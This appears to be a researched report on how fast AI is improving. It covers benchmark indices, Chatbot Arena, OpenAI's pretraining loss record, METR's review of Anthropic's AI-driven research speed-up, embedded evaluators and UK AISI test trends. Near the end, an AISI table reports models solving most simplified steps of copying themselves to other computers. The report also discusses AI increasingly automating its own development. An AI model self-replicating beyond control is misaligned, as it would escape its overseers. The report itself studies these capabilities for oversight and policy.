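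The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured rate of progress. OpenAI's own version of the index shows its frontier rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its models score higher on its version than on the original. METR's review of Anthropic found that the company's own version has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

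Epoch AI tested several measures for acceleration and found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark, showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at conditions like these. If so, part of the acceleration on other benchmarks may reflect companies training models for the kind of work those benchmarks contain. METR's horizon could have sped up for the same reason, so its agreement with those benchmarks isn't strong evidence that AI is improving faster at everything.

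### Rankings by users' votes

Benchmarks rely on answers that can be marked, but many people use chatbots for advice, drafting or conversation, where answers are harder to mark. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, a user types any question, two unnamed models reply, and the user votes for the better reply before learning which model wrote it. The site turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-type scale, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

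A ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers can't saturate, because there is always a winner, and nobody can leak the questions in advance. But it measures which answers people like. Voters can't easily check a long proof, and if both models answer a simple question correctly, the vote goes to the more attractive answer. Companies can train their models to give attractive answers. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it had released to the public.

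Popularity and capability can also diverge without any such tuning. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026 with very high benchmark scores, Mowshowitz found that most user feedback was negative. Votes help people choose a chatbot, but they are a weak measure of how fast AI is improving, because a rating compares a model only with its rivals, and a stronger model that voters find tiresome would barely change the top of the rankings.

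### Predicting text

The remaining measure, pretraining loss, needs no tasks or judges. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. At every point it assigns a probability to each possible token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

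Companies usually keep these figures secret, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models don't see in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

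GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. These changes look tiny compared with the difference in ability between the original ChatGPT and a system that settles famous conjectures. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further large changes at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

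METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Researchers expect the loss to fall more slowly over time, because under the usual scaling laws each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power.

The sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining got much better in 2026, but it is only indirect evidence about overall capability and doesn't show that AI is now improving seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously in those years, mainly because OpenAI taught them to reason at length, and OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning doesn't lower the loss at all. The earlier period therefore looks slow because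 the loss doesn't reflect most of its progress.

No one knows how low the loss can go, either. It can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.65, the same fall removed well over half. As models approach the minimum, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger gains in ability, so the curve will appear to slow even if progress doesn't.

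The data are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and it isn't clear whether the published figures account for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Comparing companies is even harder because they use different training data and tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, only because it has access to OpenAI's test set and divides text in the same way. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate.

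OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. It says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### Nine minutes or six hours?

In November 2026 Naam compared the time-horizon chart with data that outsiders had never had before, on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks AI companies' own researchers give them. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. When he instead used the five-point rule to convert the companies' index scores into time horizons, the 80% horizons were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times longer.

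The companies' own reports are more mixed than the headline comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate at the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

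Part of Naam's gap comes from the six-hour and nine-hour figures, which were extrapolated from a rule of thumb, not measured by METR. The rule was based on weaker models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

METR and OpenAI also measured task length differently. METR timed generally skilled programmers, most of whom had never seen the problem before. A specialist who works with the same code every day could often finish much sooner, by as much as a factor of ten according to estimates Naam cites. OpenAI estimated how much human work its tasks required, and nobody did them by hand to check. If OpenAI based its estimates on its own researchers, a task it counts as 16 minutes might have counted as more than two hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold difference would reduce the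 gap from 33-fold to about threefold, but the true correction could be much smaller.

Real tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may break. Such failures can greatly reduce the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on sound tasks, with β at 0.6 as before, but nobody could complete 15% of the tasks it receives. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the sound ones, and its 80% horizon drops from 3.2 hours to about 39 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and he found that the uncertainty didn't change his overall conclusion.

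Some features of OpenAI's data instead make the agents look better. The charts in its earlier report, from September, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as The Rundown AI noted. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may have learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate without any change in the models, or they may have grown more ambitious, which would lower it. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed.

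### Is the gap growing?

Naam also claims that the gap is widening because the horizon in real work grows more slowly than the one on the chart. This matters more than the size of the gap. If both horizons grew exponentially at the same rate, the one in real work would soon reach the chart's current level, but if it grows more slowly, the delay gets longer over time.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, h and β, so the success rates for two lengths of task are enough to fit it. Taking the midpoint of each range on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives:

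| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's 4.3. The 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter, and rounding in the published percentages could account for all of that growth. The 80% estimate is also extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. But Naam, using more of OpenAI's data, also found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

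The growth rate depends on the reliability required. OpenAI's agents improved at long tasks almost as quickly as the trend in METR's chart, but remained unreliable on short ones. In the fitted curve, β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, fell from about 0.7 to 0.46. One explanation is that the remaining failures come increasingly from vague requests, missing context and broken tools, which affect a ten-minute task as much as a ten-hour one. A change in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

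If the rate is the same and only the level differs, even Naam's gaps amount to a delay of a few years:

| Gap | Doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 22 months | 35 months |
| 41 times | 5.4 | 23 months | 38 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 29 months | 47 months |

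Naam finds a hundredfold gap between real work and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. He points out that this is only about seven doublings. But if the 80% horizon in real work doubled only every 18 months, even a 33-fold gap would take seven and a half years to close, and by then the trend on the chart would be far ahead again.

### How METR and others answer

METR had conceded much of this before Naam wrote, by publishing the messiness ratings and the results on rejected code. Naam credits METR and *AI 2027* with recognising that benchmark times and real working times could differ greatly. He mainly objects to people reading the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

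Supporters of the chart can also question whether 80% is the right standard, because someone who can check a result quickly may be happy with a tool that works half the time. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times in October. When the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. It seems unlikely that they would give up so much for a tool that is good only for 16-minute jobs. For work that nobody checks, though, an 80% standard is, if anything, too low.

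Other researchers have tried to measure research ability with open-ended tasks. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the agents failed at choosing what to pursue and when to change course, skills that tasks with complete instructions hardly test.

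In July 2026, METR proposed a cost-based measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the expert below that budget and more expensive above it. METR (2026) argues that most existing benchmarks of AI research are poorly suited to measuring this. Many have no human results for comparison, or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work, and agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve methods that experts have already refined.

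METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and a single contest can't represent AI research in general. But the models had to improve on work that experts had already refined over dozens of records, and the result is in dollars, which a company can compare with a salary.

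## What do AI companies disclose about their progress, and what do they keep back?

Outsiders can test a model only once its maker gives them access, and they cannot watch a company's research. Most of what they know about the pace of AI progress comes from what companies choose to publish. In 2026 the companies began to publish some of the figures they use to track their own progress. Anthropic showed METR many more of these figures, but kept the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report.

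### Launches, papers and system cards

A product launch is the hardest disclosure to fake, because customers can try the model themselves. It proves that the company had reached at least that level of capability by the launch date. It doesn't show when the company first reached that level, because the timing of a launch also depends on safety tests, the supply of chips and what rivals are doing.

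AI companies used to explain in research papers how they had made their progress. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of text it learned from and the computing power used to train it. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. Since then, outsiders have mostly had to estimate such figures.

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. Anthropic's recent cards also chart the company's progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had sped up depended heavily on where the trend was assumed to bend. If it bent at Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9-fold. If it bent at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, growth had risen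 from 15.7 to 67.4, more than fourfold, but this estimate rests on very few models after the bend.

A company that picks the tests in an index also influences whether its progress seems to speed up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while outside estimates on the original put it on the existing trend. Neither index is wrong, but Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, and that mathematics drives Epoch AI's at the top end.

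Companies also summarise their evidence, and the summary can leave out useful detail. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

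An earlier Risk Report, from February, relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that there was very little risk of that generation of models automating research with catastrophic results, but based its agreement on its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

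Executives' statements often come first and are the hardest to check. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He put AI's growing role in building the next AI first among his concerns. Eight weeks later, METR's figures gave his concerns considerable support. But when he wrote, most readers had no way to tell whether he was giving an informed warning or boasting about Anthropic's products.

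### Releasing models in small steps

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models step by step. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that it and others could look for misuse along the way. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and write rules. Gradual release also lets the company learn from faults that its testers missed but users find, and lets everyone make their early mistakes with weaker systems.

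The argument depends on the steps being small and the public getting each model soon after the company does. If companies keep their strongest models internal, schools, employers and lawmakers adjust to a system its maker has already surpassed, and they face a larger jump at the next release. Brinsa adds that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

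Companies sometimes have good reasons to hold a model back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in safety tests, and few supporters of gradual release would have wanted it on sale. Announcements can also give the public some of the information that a release would. OpenAI's mathematics papers in October showed what an unreleased model could do, and mathematicians could start adjusting at once. But people learned only about the abilities that OpenAI chose to demonstrate, whereas customers would have tried the model on many other tasks.

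### How far behind is the public?

A few well-documented cases give a rough idea of the lag between a company having a model and customers getting it:

| Model | First date known | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | Scores announced December 2024 | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Results announced August 2026 | September 2026 | About 1 month |
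| OpenAI's model that solved Navier–Stokes | Result announced September 8, 2026 | Still unreleased on October 6 | At least 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended July 2026 | Still unreleased on November 5 | At least 3 months |

Lags measured from an announcement are minimums, because the company may have had the model for some time before announcing it. The date for Model 2 comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which also lists a Model 3 that finished training in August–September and a Model 4 that finished in September–October. In 2026, customers probably get a model one to four months after the company has it working, if they get it at all.

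The lag in capability can be smaller than the dates suggest. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date on METR's chart as a model that Anthropic did release, and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model.

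At that pace, a lag of one to four months between internal and public models amounts to a gap of 2.4 to 9.7 points. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so the best internal model could handle tasks about 1.4 to 4 times as long as the best public one. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rule comes from Epoch AI's version of the index, not Anthropic's. It is more certain that the same lag now means a larger gap. A three-month lag meant a gap of 4 points when Anthropic was gaining about 15 points a year, and it now means 7.

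Zvi Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's public chart of pretraining loss, published in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra, showed an internal model some way ahead of that release. Companies can also run any model at a far larger scale than their customers can afford, so even a released model may do more for its maker than for the public.

### Figures from inside the companies

In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code under the engineer's direction. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The figure is still useful for showing when output changed. Daily output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, started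 to climb in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 when models began to work on their own for longer.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures of how fast frontier AI is improving. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle sola* reports that the company offered them as a better way to understand this pace, now that AI systems have begun to automate much of their own development. The best-known result is that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work.

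The share of work Claude leads is a better measure of its independence than a count of the code it writes, but it depends on how Anthropic divides up its research and what it counts as leading. If Claude mostly leads small, routine pieces, the 26% of work it leads could account for a much smaller share of the progress. METR's findings in the autumn are consistent with this. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model fully on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

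Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

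Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will underestimate the progress in algorithms by the same factor. If analysts believe that a model took 4 × 10^26 operations but it took 10^26, they have credited to hardware a fourfold gain that came from better algorithms. Kaplan's account also means that computing power explains less of the pace of improvement than outsiders thought. Analysts can count chips and photograph data centres, but improved training methods are harder to observe. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot yet redo their estimates.

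### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside look so far at any company's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

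According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and documents on research AI had done on its own. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive. METR worked entirely from records and interviews, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

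It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project shared this view, but not all. The estimates behind it vary a good deal:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
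| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An analyst must also assume how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions stretch or compress the top of the scale and produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

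It offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to broader and vaguer work, where agents do much worse than benchmarks suggest, according to OpenAI's and Google's own data. METR also warns that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But it also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and that the index had at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

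### Why unreleased models change the trend

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure, 1.9 times, is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Including these models makes a seemingly minor difference to the figure, but it matters more for judging whether Anthropic made one big jump or is now moving faster all the time.

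Suppose a company's score had been rising by 15 points a year. It could then jump once by 7 points and resume its old pace, or it could start rising by 29 points a year and continue at that rate. After six months the score has risen by 14.5 points in either case, so no test can distinguish the two. After a year the gains are 22 and 29 points. Distinguishing the two therefore requires scores from later models, and in the autumn of 2026 several of those models were internal to Anthropic.

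Mowshowitz says the public models alone could support a case for a jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks that case no longer holds once the internal models are included. dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Progress would then still have sped up lastingly, but by less than the headline figure.

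In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reasoning training, which OpenAI had benefited from a year earlier, rather than from AI's help. Epoch AI found that the best score across the industry began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace has roughly doubled once, and the industry's frontier is not moving at four times its original pace, as it would be if AI's help had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

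If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace comes from catching up and should level off. If it comes from help from AI instead, that help could keep increasing as the models improve. The public scores fit both explanations.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began could still be right. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of the causes.

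Staff gave mixed accounts. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

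Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review. Capability grows through both computing power and better algorithms. Cotra calculates that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. That range assumes that computing power supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth.

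Better algorithms need researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output follows the square root of their product, so a company needs nine times the labour to triple output with the same computing. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to roughly 10 times, close to the 12 that staff reported.

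The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cotra says the figure could plausibly be well above or below 10. Kaplan's statement would lower the result somewhat. If computing had supplied only a fifth of the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would need to be 2.25 times as fast, and the square of that is about 5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### What Anthropic removed

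METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say where the redactions affected them, and list in general terms what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the current pace.

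Public readers therefore have only the benchmark index, which METR says was not the most informative evidence, and must trust METR about the rest. For example, METR reports that it saw no significant limits on algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more details, which outsiders can't examine.

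METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies for criticising redactions. Anthropic had planned a check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but dropped it halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

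There is still some reason to trust the result. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Well-informed people changed their minds after seeing the internal data or METR's account of it, which suggests that public evidence alone had led them to underestimate the pace.

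### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company's staff, data or models. The autumn review at Anthropic began under different terms, before the company adopted this arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

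| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with approval | Anthropic decides what appears |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | Without approval | Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Like that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Similar to the second level | Narrow redactions, to which METR can object publicly |
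| OpenAI (four organisations) | An agreed scope for each | Independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to the company's internal systems. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because the companies feared exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

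A right to request delays could matter more for findings about the pace of AI progress than for most others. A report on a security failure is still useful three months late, but an estimate of the best internal model's capabilities may be out of date by then because the company has built a better one.

Redaction is likely to remain a problem too. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share for commercial reasons, and estimates of the pace of progress depend on this information. Embedded evaluators may therefore tell the public more about how carefully a company behaves than about how fast its AI is improving. Direct access to models helps evaluators judge the pace. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the organization used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report in the first half of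 2026.

Anthropic argues that this system lets evaluators see sensitive material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it can work yet. Accountants can audit private books because everybody agrees on what the accounts should show, but there are no settled methods for judging the risk of losing control of an AI system. Experts who see the same evidence can therefore reasonably disagree, and a verdict without the evidence doesn't help others develop better methods. METR's review partly supports her view, because its team could not agree on how fast Anthropic was progressing.

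### Reasons to exaggerate and to conceal

When METR's review appeared, Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company in that position benefits from appearing to speed up, because investors pay for expected growth, customers want the supplier that will be ahead next year, and researchers like to join the leader. Investors can take even a warning that the technology is moving dangerously fast as evidence that it works.

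The same company has reasons to play down its progress, because details help competitors and alarming figures invite regulation. For Anthropic, a twofold speed-up is also a formal threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle growing risks, refers to "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches this point when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already reached it.

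Anthropic's official speed-up figures have so far been lower than METR's. Its system card for Opus 5.5 in September gave at least 1.5, the Haiku card gave 1.7, and the August Risk Report gave less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The low figures could equally reflect caution or self-interest, and some of them predate the models that raised METR's estimate.

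Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such documents, so the statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview. However, lawyers also list many risks in these filings, because investors can't easily sue over a danger the company has disclosed.

Publishing its loss record had a clearer downside for OpenAI, which acknowledged that the figures give competitors a better picture of where it stands but said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. But the record also shows OpenAI's progress speeding up steeply, and a company whose progress had flattened would have been less eager to publish it. Voluntary figures therefore probably make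 the industry's progress look faster than it is. In a rare disclosure of an unexciting result, Google acknowledged in its Gemini 4 report that its research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

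## What do governments learn about the pace, and how well do officials understand it?

Governments can test AI models themselves and pass laws that require companies to report, so they don't have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Britain and the United States have set up testing bodies, and the British results are some of the best public evidence on how fast AI is improving. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed reporting laws, but legislators wrote these laws to uncover dangers and accidents, so they reveal much less about speed.

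### Britain's test results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a conversation about the pace of AI. In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating and the pace surprised even them. He announced the institute that November.

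AISI at first shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public got its first overview in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report is meant to cut through hype and misinformation and to inform policy. The main trends that AISI reported, for models released up to October 2025, were:

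| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks that suit someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps of copying itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | 60% above them |

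Start and end points like these show how far models have come, but not whether progress is speeding up. The report's most useful figure on that question was the time horizon for cyber tasks, which doubled about every eight months. That figure was soon out of date. By February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so it was growing about 5.9-fold a year rather than 2.8-fold. AISI published the new estimate in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded even the faster trend.

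Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tests themselves are a bigger problem, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens of text per task, a small allowance. Without that limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

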